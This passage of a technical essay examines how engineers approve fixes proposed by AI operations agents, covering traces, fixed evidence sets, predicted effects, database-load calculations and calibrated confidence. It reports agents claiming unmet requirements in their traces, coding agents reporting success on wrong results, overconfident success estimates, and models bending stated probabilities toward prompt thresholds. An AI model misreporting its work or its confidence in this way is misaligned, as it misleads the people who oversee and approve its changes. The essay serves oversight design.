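Correct diagnoses also had gaps. Lu and colleagues scored how well each agent reported the links along which the fault had spread, with 1 for a perfect account. If a fault spread along three links and an agent reported three, two of them correct, it would score 0.67. No combination of agent and model averaged more than that, even on the faults it diagnosed correctly. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet in one agent raised the share of correct diagnoses from 79% to 90%, but the link score for correct diagnoses rose only from 0.66 to 0.67.

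Other work also suggests that agents can reach the right answer without a verified path to it. Lu and colleagues cite OpenRCA 2.0, a set of test incidents on which 76.0% of agents named a correct service but only 61.5% followed a verified path to it. If both figures are shares of the same runs, at least about a fifth of the right answers lacked a verified path. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model, followed a chaotic or unverified process. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) warns that a score based only on the final cause can't distinguish reasoning from "keyword luck".

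An incomplete account doesn't prove that the agent reasoned badly, since it may have left out some of its reasoning. A diagnosis that is right by luck does no immediate harm, because the fix still works, but it can do harm later if a team takes the agent's run of successes to mean that its reasoning is sound and stops examining it.

Lu and colleagues also counted the kinds of mistake in each run on a second set of incidents, and the result is more useful to an approver. Runs that ended in a wrong diagnosis had an average of 3.29 kinds of mistake, compared with 0.71 for runs that ended in a right one. An approver who could see which checks the agent had skipped would therefore have a clue to whether it was wrong, which a well-written account doesn't provide. These counts don't show whether people would use the clue.

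### What people do with an agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, does tasks on the web and displays a trace, which here means a list of its steps with descriptions, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or broke down, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order the pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the saving from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Many participants in the study found the list of steps wordy and repetitive.

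The second study tried shorter summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the specification. Each format had its own three tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a few cited the mere presence of evidence.

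For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace, so that clicking a requirement or an assumption opened the relevant step and screenshot. Each participant judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one, and half of each four were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the original and 77.1% with the redesign. The published averages fit only one set of counts:

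| | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 24) | 11 | 11 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The redesign didn't reduce wrong approvals. The small gain in accuracy came from two fewer wrong rejections, which could easily be chance. People also rejected wrong answers faster, but that could be chance too.

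The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the redesign, the difference disappeared. With so few people, the size of the rise in confidence on wrong answers is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from almost nothing to a very large effect), but nothing in the results suggests that the extra confidence was justified.

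The green ticks beside the requirements may be part of the reason, as the researchers suggest. A tick looked like an independent check, but it meant only that the agent had claimed in its trace to have met the requirement, even when it hadn't. On a proposal to restart the cache, a tick beside "Database ruled out" would have the same problem unless a separate program had tested that claim.

Links to sources can also reassure people who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and some participants got citations taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They checked the citations on only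 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), although they just had to hold the mouse over a number to see the web address.

According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random. But in the detailed results, people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, and when they had checked the random citations, they trusted the answers no more than those without any (7.55 against 7.73). So irrelevant citations seem to raise trust mainly among people who don't check them. The study didn't measure whether people acted on the answers, and an engineer in an outage has more reason to check than someone paid two dollars to ask a chatbot questions. But if approvers open one link in ten, a row of accurate links to memory graphs will reassure them more than it informs them.

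Engineers may also question a diagnosis less than they question a fix. For *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) interviewed six on-call engineers about an agent of the same name that diagnoses faults and suggests repairs. All six relied on the diagnosis for their first hypothesis and doubted the recommended fixes. Their trust in the diagnosis was justified in tests, where ARGUS named the right cause for all ten faults that the researchers introduced. In the cache incident, the same habit would miss the mistake, because the mistake is in the diagnosis and restarting a leaking cache is a sensible fix.

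### Taking the choice away from the agent

The simplest way to stop the agent from choosing all the evidence is to require a fixed set of charts for each type of alert. Whenever checkout slowed, whatever the agent concluded, a program would attach the response times of checkout, the database and the cache, along with a week of memory use and every release in the past day. The agent could add charts but not remove any. In the cache incident, the approver would see the database slow down just after the release.

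ARGUS applies a related rule to the agent's investigation rather than to the display. It doesn't accept a diagnosis until the agent has gathered a minimum set of evidence for that type of alert. If a program keeps crashing, for example, the agent must retrieve the program's current state and logs. Senja and colleagues didn't test ARGUS without the rule, so its perfect score doesn't show that the rule helped.

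Fixed charts can miss a new kind of fault because somebody chooses them in advance, from faults the team has already seen. Five ordinary-looking charts could then make the agent's diagnosis seem more thoroughly checked than it is. The charts also take time to read, and four of the six engineers already found ARGUS's reports too dense to use under stress. A team would have to keep the set small and revise it after each incident that the charts failed to show.

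Another remedy is to make the agent state the strongest fact against its diagnosis. For the cache, that would be "Database response times jumped at 14:03, a minute after a release, and a leak doesn't explain this". One such sentence could be more useful than all the supporting graphs. But the agent that overlooked this fact would also have to choose it, and might instead offer a weaker one, such as "Eight nodes are still below their memory limit".

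Lu and colleagues' results suggest that prompting an agent to check its work improves its diagnoses but doesn't stop it from misreading the evidence. They gave agents a profile of the available data before the investigation and told them to audit their work and reconcile the answer with the evidence. The share of correct diagnoses rose in all 14 combinations they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Agents left fewer claimed links untested, but they misread what the telemetry meant about as often as before (13.6% of runs, against 11.8%). An agent may therefore find the jump at 14:03 and still mistake it for an effect of the leak.

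A separate model instructed to argue for rejection wouldn't be biased toward the leak diagnosis, but it would object to every proposal, including the right ones. It could truthfully argue against the rollback by pointing out that four cache nodes are nearly out of memory. If approvers can't tell a strong objection from a weak one, contrary facts will make them more reluctant to approve anything, but no better at telling right proposals from wrong ones. A team should therefore test this remedy on both kinds of proposal.

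Missing data should be reported separately, because it is easily mistaken for a sign that nothing is wrong. A flat error graph can mean that there were no errors or that the program recording them had stopped. ARGUS lists its failed queries. In the tests, 7 of its 82 queries failed, mostly because it lacked permission to see something. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the participant thought the other summaries conveyed unfounded confidence.

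A list of failed queries doesn't show which queries the agent never made. An engineer told Senja and colleagues about a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that a system couldn't fetch a piece of software. The software was missing because a clean-up rule in the company's Amazon account had deleted it. ARGUS had no access to that account, and nothing in its report made that clear.

A program can compare the fixed set of charts with what the agent looked at and print "Database response times: not examined" or "Amazon account: no access". However, every investigation leaves something out, and the program won't report a gap in an area that nobody thought to include in the set.

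## Predicting effects the approver can check

Even if the cache were leaking, restarting it could bring the shop down. The diagnosis and its evidence cover only what has already happened, so the approver also needs a prediction of what the fix will do that they can check against later measurements.

### What counts as a prediction

A predicted effect is a statement that can prove false. It gives the measurement that will move, how far and by when, and what happens next if it doesn't. "Restarting the cache will relieve memory pressure and improve performance" does none of this, and something in the shop will probably improve within the hour anyway. For the rollback, the agent could write:

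> Checkout response time falls from 4 seconds to under 1 second within five minutes. If it doesn't, put the 14:02 release back and look for another cause.

A prediction can have all these parts and still be useless. "Memory use on each restarted node falls by 80% within a minute, or the restart stops" would come true even if the cache weren't leaking, because any restart clears a node's memory. A good prediction would probably fail if the diagnosis were wrong. For example, if the cache is slowing checkout, restarting it should make it respond faster. But the cache's response time is already normal, so an accurate "before" figure would show that there is nothing to improve.

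### The load on the database

The approver needs to know about likely harm as well as likely benefit. Suppose the shop makes 20,000 reads a second and the cache serves 95% of them, which leaves 1,000 for the database. The slow query has cut the database's capacity to 4,000 reads a second.

Restarting three of the 12 nodes sends their quarter of the reads, 5,000 a second, straight to the database. The other nodes still miss 5% of the remaining 15,000, which adds 750, so the database gets 5,750. If the reads are spread evenly over the nodes, the general formula is:

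database reads = total reads × [1 − h × (1 − e)]

Here h is the share of reads that a full cache serves and e is the fraction of the cache that is empty.

| Nodes empty at once | Reads reaching the database each second | Can the database cope? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Yes |
| One | about 2,583 | Yes |
| Two | about 4,167 | No |
| Three | 5,750 | No |

With three nodes empty, the database would fall short of demand by 1,750 reads a second. Those reads would wait or fail, which would hurt search and product pages as well as checkout. The empty nodes refill from the database's responses, so the overload would slow the refilling and last longer.

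Restarting one node at a time is survivable only if each node refills before the next one restarts. With the agent's 60-second wait, the second node would go down while the first was still nearly empty, and the load would reach about 4,100. Waiting 20 minutes for each node to refill would make the whole restart take about four hours and would not fix the slow query.

The rest of the proposal could be accurate and the approver still wouldn't know that the database can't take the load. The command gives the batch size, the blast radius lists the services that use the cache, and the agent's reasons are about memory. To work out whether the database can take the load, the approver needs the total reads, the share the cache serves and the database's current limit, which appear nowhere else in the proposal.

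The calculation also protects an approver who can't judge the diagnosis, because restarting three nodes at a time would be dangerous even if the leak were real. But neither a bearable load nor a small blast radius shows that the restart will help.

### Where predictions come from

A team can get predictions from five sources, and each has its own blind spot.

| Source | What it can foresee | What it can miss |
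|---|---|---|
| Dry run, which reports what a change would do without making it | Which machines the command would touch, and whether the command is valid | How the system behaves afterwards |
| Calculation | Effects that follow from known quantities, such as database load | Anything outside the formula, such as programs that retry failed reads |
| Simulation on a copy of the system | Knock-on effects between services | Anything the copy lacks, such as real traffic or today's release |
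| Canary, a trial on a small part of the real system | How the real system responds | Harm that appears only at full scale, or later |
| Record of similar fixes | How often a fix has worked, and how quickly | Ways in which today is different |

A dry run of the restart would list 12 nodes in four batches, with no errors. A simulation on a copy of the system could reveal the overload, but only if the copy included the slow query. On a copy made that morning, the database would be fast and the restart might look safe. The record of past restarts could mislead in the same way. If nine of the last ten cache restarts went well, the database was probably healthy each of those times. Some of the slowdowns that prompted those restarts may also have ended by themselves.

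A canary restart of one node would add about 1,583 reads a second to the database's load without breaking anything. An engineer who concluded from this that restarting three nodes was safe would overload the database, because three times that increase plus the original 1,000 reads a second is about 5,750. The canary can still provide a measured increase per node for this calculation. It also needs its own approval, because the restarted node loses its entries.

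To find out whether a fix works, the approver has to compare the canary with the unchanged part of the system. If the agent rolls back one of the ten checkout servers, average checkout time will barely change, but that server should become faster than the other nine because it no longer runs the slow query. Restarting one cache node should produce no such difference, because all 12 nodes already answer at their normal speed.

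### Stop conditions

The last part of a prediction covers what happens if it fails. It works best as a stop condition, a limit that the team sets beforehand and a program enforces. For a restart of one node at a time, it could be "Stop if the database receives more than 3,500 reads a second for 30 seconds, or if the first node is no faster than the others after its refill." The read threshold limits the harm, and the speed check keeps the engineer from spending four hours on a fix that isn't working.

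A stop condition can't make a dangerous change safe if the harm comes all at once. If the program stopped the original restart after the first batch, three nodes would already be empty. Even if they refilled at the normal, steady rate, the load would stay above 4,000 for more than seven minutes. The approver should see how bad the situation could already be when the stop takes effect. The limit that triggers the stop also needs room for ordinary variation, or a brief spike in traffic could halt the right fix.

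### Experiments on operators who accept or reject plans

Human-factors researchers have run experiments in which a person accepts or rejects an automated plan while its display adds reasons and then predictions. Many of these experiments use a model that Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, explains that it draws on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand them and project what will happen next. The model has three matching levels:

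- **Level 1:** the agent's goal, status and proposed action.
- **Level 2:** its reasoning.
- **Level 3:** the outcomes it expects, with their uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues suggested that a person short of time might need to see only the proposed action and the projected outcome. That might suit an engineer at 14:12, but nobody had tested the idea when Bhaskara wrote.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked people to direct unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered another as second choice. Each person completed eight missions with each of three displays, which differed in how much information they gave, and the agent's recommendation was wrong in three of each eight. Bhaskara reports the rates for the two fuller displays and the gain over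 the simplest one, so the rates for the simplest display, in the first column, are calculated by subtraction. The d′ and c values are approximate because they are calculated from these averages.

| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons, projections and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong plans rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.83 | 1.57 | 2.10 |
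| Readiness to accept, c | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.17 |

Wrong approvals fell from 45% to 19%, and people didn't take longer or report a heavier workload.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from predictions, because the last display added both projections and notes about uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". A follow-on experiment by Stowers and colleagues separated the two. According to Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, adding uncertainty improved decisions, most clearly the rejection of wrong plans. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from warnings about what the agent didn't know. Bhaskara points out that Stowers and colleagues didn't report the statistics needed to tell whether projections alone had helped.

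Showing people predictions has also led to worse results. Bhaskara describes a 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. When the display added a graph of how each route would affect the team's resources, people used more fuel than when it showed only the agent's reasoning.

### A larger experiment, and a review

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a similar task with many more decisions. Each student completed 200 missions and had up to 25 seconds in each to accept the vehicle that a program recommended or choose the other one. The program's recommendation was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, graphs also showed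 each vehicle's scores and the predicted effect of conditions such as rain on those scores.

| | Weights only | With reasons and projections |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Readiness to accept, c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

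(One table in the paper prints the two acceptance rates in the opposite order, but its detailed figures and statistical tests agree with the order here.)

The fuller display helped people distinguish right advice from wrong, but almost entirely because they accepted more of the right advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. This is a better result than in the dermatology study, where written explanations led lay people to accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. A similar display for approving fixes would shorten some outages but wouldn't prevent many bad changes.

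*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, six of which asked people to respond to an agent's proposals. In three of the six, people accepted correct proposals and rejected wrong ones more often when the agent was more transparent. None of the six found a change in workload, and the effect on response time was mixed. In one of them, airline pilots checked proposed diversions less when the display explained more, which may have saved effort or let mistakes through.

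The review adds that no study reported a decline in decision accuracy. But Tatasciore and colleagues say that a 2021 experiment cited in the review found poorer discrimination and fewer correct rejections with more information. Loft worked on both experiments, so this description deserves some weight. *Transparent systems, opaque results* also reports mixed effects, summarizing a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. In that summary, transparency brought a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed, but people also depended more on the automation.

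### Why these results look better than those on explanations

Training is probably part of the answer. Tatasciore and colleagues taught the students the task for 20 minutes, gave them 20 practice missions without advice, and told them after every mission whether they and the program had been right. In the practice missions, the students chose the better vehicle 82% to 84% of the time, so they were already more accurate than the program. The rates in the table work out to about 82.5% accuracy with the simpler display and 86.5% with the fuller one. Being able to do a task puts people in a good position to use someone else's working, and an engineer covering an unfamiliar service lacks that advantage.

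The projections were also easy to check, though this doesn't seem to fully explain the results. A student could compare the program's graph with the map and alerts on the same screen, much as someone in the maze studies could see a highlighted route crossing a wall. When the advice was wrong, the student could also see that the program had left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect, yet the graphs raised correct rejections by only one percentage point.

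Mercado and colleagues may have found a larger improvement because their agent made a different kind of error. The facts on its display were always accurate, and its plans were wrong only when they didn't account for outside information that the participants had, such as the commander's intentions. A fuller display made it easier to spot what a plan had left out. It could likewise help an approver who knows that the checkout team was nervous about today's release, but not one who has only the agent's figures. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this is only a likely explanation.

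The design of the studies also helped, because whenever the recommended plan was wrong, the alternative on the screen was right. An engineer who refuses the restart still has no fix. Across the field, Van de Merwe and colleagues count 12 of the 17 studies as using non-experts such as students, and only four as using experts.

Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which people knew beforehand how reliable the program was. More information helped them reject wrong advice when they expected the program to be unreliable, but not when they expected it to be reliable. They may not have looked closely enough at the display when they expected the program to be right. If so, predictions will protect approvers least when an agent has a good record, unless a program checks the predictions.

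None of these experiments isolates how a prediction affects someone approving a production change. The main reason to include one is that it can reveal a problem, such as a database overload, that nothing else on the screen would show.

### When the prediction is the agent's guess

If the agent's language model simply wrote the prediction "Database load will rise slightly", the prediction is no more independent of the diagnosis than the agent's reasons are. A made-up number would be no better, however precise.

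Even a correct calculation can give a wrong prediction if the agent starts from a wrong number. Suppose the database handles 40 reads at a time. Each read normally takes 4 milliseconds, so the database can serve 10,000 a second. Since 14:03 each read has taken 10 milliseconds, so it can now serve only 4,000. An agent that never looked at the database would probably use the normal limit and report that 5,750 reads a second would take up only 58% of capacity. The restart would look safe, even though that load exceeds the current limit.

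The display should therefore name the source of each prediction and the age of its inputs:

| Source | Wording on the proposal |
|---|---|
| Agent's guess | "Agent's estimate, not tested: database load will rise slightly." |
| Calculation | "Calculated: 5,750 reads a second against a limit of 4,000. Traffic and database speed measured at 14:12." |
| Simulation | "Simulated for one minute on a copy without the 14:02 release." |
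| Canary | "Measured on one node at 14:15: load rose by 1,583 reads a second." |
| Past fixes | "Nine of the last ten restarts ended the slowdown. The database was healthy in all ten." |

The program that runs the calculation or simulation should label the prediction, because an agent could guess a number and label it "calculated". The program should also take current values from telemetry and mark any that are missing or old. For example, "Database limit: 10,000, from a load test in June" would give an engineer a reason to ask what the limit is now.

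A label could still reassure people more than it should, as the green ticks did in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned trace. None of the experiments here tested labels like these. It would be safer not to rely on the approver noticing that a prediction is a guess. For a change that could take down checkout, the program could hold the proposal back until it had at least calculated the load from current measurements. It could also refuse any batch size that exceeded the limit, which would block the three-node restart before it reached the engineer. A restart of one node at a time would still get through, and the engineer would have to reject it based on the diagnosis.

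## Stating confidence the approver can use

An engineer deciding whether to approve a cache restart based on an agent's diagnosis wants to know how likely the agent is to be right. A label of "95% confident" on the proposal helps only if about 95% of proposals with that label turn out to be right, and if the engineer knows what the figure refers to and how sure they need to be before approving.

### Calibration and ranking

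An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 proposals that it marks 80% should be right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, a team groups proposals by stated confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

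Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, marking 60 of them 95% confident and the other 40 80% confident. In both groups, 80% prove right (48 of 60 and 32 of 40). The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the larger group and zero in the smaller one, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points. These confidence figures are useless for choosing between proposals, even though a 9-point error sounds tolerable, because proposals marked 95% are no more likely to be right than those marked 80%.

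How well a score ranks right proposals above wrong ones therefore needs a separate measure. The most common is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right proposal has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a score that ranks no better than chance, as in this example, and 1 for a score that ranks perfectly.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares two imaginary agents that review code. One is always 70% confident that a submission is correct, while the other is 95% confident for correct submissions and 30% for incorrect ones. The paper recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If 70% of the submissions are correct, the constant agent scores 0.21 and the other about 0.03. Ranking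 them by calibration error alone would wrongly favor the constant agent, whose error is zero, over the other, whose error is 12.5 points. The second agent has that error because the submissions it rates at 95% are always correct and those it rates at 30% never are.

### How sure an approver should be

Let p be the probability that a proposal is right, A the cost of a wrong approval and R the cost of a wrong rejection. An approver who says yes has a 1 − p chance of paying A, and one who says no has a p chance of paying R. Saying yes is cheaper on average when

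(1 − p) × A < p × R, which rearranges to p > A / (A + R).

If a wrong approval and a wrong rejection are equally harmful, the threshold for approval is 50% confidence that the fix will work. If a wrong approval does ten times as much harm, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. An engineer who approves a risky change because it will "probably" work is using the threshold for equally harmful mistakes.

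By this rule, the engineer should approve all 60 proposals marked 95%. The table shows what that would cost at ten to one.

| | If 95% were right, as stated | With 80% right, as it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all 60 | 3 wrong approvals, cost 30 | 12 wrong approvals, cost 120 |
| Reject all 60 | 57 wrong rejections, cost 57 | 48 wrong rejections, cost 48 |

Approving everything cost two and a half times as much as rejecting everything, although the agent's stated confidence had made it seem about half as costly. Underconfidence would have done less damage. If the agent had marked the proposals 80% and 95% had been right, the engineer would have rejected them all at a cost of 57, when approving them would have cost 30. That error would have added 27 to the cost, compared with 72 for the overconfident agent.

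A calibrated probability also helps the engineer decide how much to check the evidence before approving or rejecting the fix. At 80%, rejecting is the better immediate decision, and its expected harm is 0.8 times that of a wrong rejection. A check that settles the question is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than that. At 95%, approving is the better immediate decision, and the limit falls to 0.5 times the harm of a wrong rejection. At 99%, the limit is 0.1, so the engineer should probably approve without checking further.

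### What the percentage refers to

"92% confident" could mean that the agent is 92% sure the cache is leaking, that the restart will fix checkout, or that nothing else will break. The threshold applies to the probability that the whole proposal is right, which is usually lower than any of these. For the restart, an agent might estimate:

- an 80% chance that the cache is leaking and slowing checkout,
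- a 90% chance that the restart fixes checkout, if so,
- an 85% chance that the restart does no unacceptable harm, if both of those hold.

The probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 61%. At ten to one, approval requires about 91%, so an approver who saw only the 90% would come close to approving a fix that falls far short. To reach 91% overall, an agent would need about 97% at every step.

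The agent has to estimate each probability assuming the earlier claims are true. If it estimated the chance that a restart fixes checkout without assuming there is a leak, that estimate would already include the doubt about the leak, and multiplying would count the doubt twice. The product also leaves out cases where the diagnosis is wrong but the change works anyway, so the true chance of success could be slightly higher than 61%.

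In the cache incident, the third figure, the chance of no harm, is the easiest estimate to improve. Calculating the database load for a three-node restart puts that chance close to zero, so the whole product is also close to zero, however sure the agent is about the leak.

An agent can also be confident that a command will run when the approver needs to know whether it will fix the problem. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents that wrote code to carry out tasks in business-management software. They almost always reported success, even when the result was wrong. The software returned an error if the code was faulty, but not if the code ran and broke a company policy. Similarly, a restart command can finish without an error and leave checkout slow.

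Separate confidence figures for the diagnosis and the fix would also suit the engineers Senja and colleagues interviewed, who relied on an agent's diagnoses but doubted its fixes. They can't tell whether a single percentage covers the diagnosis or the fix.

### Estimating confidence from past incidents

An early attempt to attach a calibrated probability to a diagnosis came from Microsoft. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, worked with incidents in a large company's cloud services, where OpenAI's GPT-4 named the right root cause 43.4% of the time. They didn't ask the model that made the diagnosis how sure it was. A separate use of GPT-4 estimated the confidence in three steps:

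1. It retrieved similar past incidents, about 15 on average, with their known causes, and judged repeatedly whether they contained enough evidence to assess the new one. The share of "yes" answers became one score.
2. It rated the proposed cause against the same past incidents several times, and the average became a second score.
3. A program used 2,000 other incidents with known causes to convert the two scores into a probability, choosing the conversion that gave the lowest calibration error.

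The calibration error was 5.3 to 8.4 points, depending on which model made the diagnoses. Without judging whether there was enough evidence, the error was 15.6 to 21.9 points. When there was too little evidence, the model tended to rate wrong causes too high and right ones too low.

A low calibration error doesn't show that confidence scores separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Giving every GPT-4 diagnosis a score of 43%, roughly its overall success rate, would also have produced an error near zero. Human ratings are better evidence. People who compared the diagnoses scored 80–100% with the true causes judged 86% of them clearly or very similar. That is about twice the overall success rate, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because GPT-4 itself judged which diagnoses counted as correct for the overall rate.

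Even that group falls short of the ten-to-one threshold. If every similar diagnosis led to a right fix and every dissimilar one to a wrong fix, approving 100 fixes from the group would produce a total loss of 140, compared with 86 for rejecting them all. The confidence estimate could still help an engineer decide which diagnosis to investigate first, since a mistake there does little harm.

Published measurements of calibration in newer operations agents are hard to find. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had language models read 600 short extracts from system logs, decide whether each showed a fault and state the cause in one sentence. They scored the decisions but not the causes. They also tested two methods of correcting a model's bias toward one answer, and neither helped consistently. That bias affects how often a model reports a fault, so correcting it would do little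 for an engineer who already knows at 14:12 that there is one.

The closest evidence comes from coding agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three agents completed 22% to 35% of their tasks, and all overestimated their chances of success. In one example, the estimate was 72% before the agent had written any code and rose to 78% partway through because the agent seemed to have diagnosed the problem correctly. Newer models have since come out, and an operations agent with a higher success rate would have less room to be overconfident. Still, a team shouldn't assume its agent is calibrated without measuring it.

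### Keeping the costs out of the agent's prompt

A designer might tell the agent that wrong approvals are ten times as harmful and ask it for both a probability and a recommendation. This should change the recommendation but not the probability, since the chance that the cache is leaking doesn't depend on how much harm an outage would do.

Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this with four language models that reviewed code changes. Each model saw the same changes under two sets of instructions, with the rest of the prompt identical. One set made rejecting a good change as costly as accepting a bad one. The other made accepting a bad change ten times as costly and gave the matching threshold. The researchers then applied the ten-to-one threshold to both sets of probabilities. In the last two columns, 1 is the cost of rejecting everything.

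| Reviewer | Average shift in stated risk | Shift beyond ordinary variation | Cost, using probabilities from the ten-to-one prompt | Cost, using probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 points | 3.8 points | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 points | 6.8 points | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 15.3 points | 4.9 points | 3.53 | 1.08 |

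The stated probability moves with the decision policy, but by less than the first column suggests. Most of the shift in that column is the variation that appears when a model is asked the same question twice. The rest is clear for three of the four models but could be chance for DeepSeek. The study also can't separate the effect of the costs from that of the threshold, because the two changed together. Mistral's model seems to have copied the threshold in many cases. In one set of tests, it gave exactly the threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases, and in none of the 80 matching cases where the prompt didn't include the threshold.

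In a closely controlled subset of the tests, three of the models gave lower risk estimates on average when the prompt said that accepting a bad change would have worse consequences. An operations agent that did the same would sound most confident about the changes that could do the most harm.

Kudum and colleagues suggest asking for the probability without mentioning costs, then applying the threshold in ordinary code. This is easy to do for infrastructure fixes, and a team can then change its threshold without changing what the probability means. A separate problem is that the answer varies when the same question is repeated. Subtracting the second column from the first suggests that it varies by roughly 10 to 13 points, enough to take the same proposal from well above 0.91 to well below it. Averaging several answers, as *PACE-LM* did, should reduce this variation.

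Better probabilities didn't make the reviewers useful at ten to one. When the researchers also calibrated the scores and combined them with a fifth model's score, the system rejected every change. Half the changes were bad by design, probably a higher share than most teams face. But the result shows that removing bias from a score can't add evidence the reviewer never had.

### What people do with a displayed confidence

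In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own guess and then chose between it and an AI's. The AI was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%. Half the participants also saw the AI's confidence, stated as "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

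People who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level. Those who saw the figure used it sensibly, but their final answers were no more accurate. The cases where the AI was unsure were also hard for people, so their own guesses in those cases were no better than the AI's.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines what people infer when they see no confidence figure. In the study, 301 participants read a language model's answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which was calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and never shown to participants. For the three models tested,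 this hidden confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants' estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60 when they read the models' ordinary explanations. On the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, this is a drop from about 1.0 to 0.3. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which fits the earlier evidence that narratives increase reliance. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave only the answer and the model's confidence.

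People trusted answers worded "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's hidden confidence, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated, and people more reliably rated right answers above wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because knowing that the model was probably wrong didn't help them find the right answer.

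These two results probably understate how much calibrated confidence could help an approver. In a two-answer task where both mistakes are equally bad, someone with no better information should follow the AI even at 55% confidence, so learning the confidence wouldn't change the best decision. For an approver, accepting a wrong fix might be ten times as harmful as refusing a right one, even counting the longer outage. That approver should accept a proposal at 95% and refuse it at 80%, even with no idea what the right fix is.

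The best support for displaying uncertainty comes from *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023). In an experiment with 445 people on three prediction tasks, those who saw how uncertain the AI was made slightly more accurate decisions than those who saw only its prediction (p = 0.049). The researchers first used the known answers to verify that the uncertainty estimates were good. They point out that a deployed system couldn't do this, so the small gain is a best case.

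### When the displayed confidence is wrong

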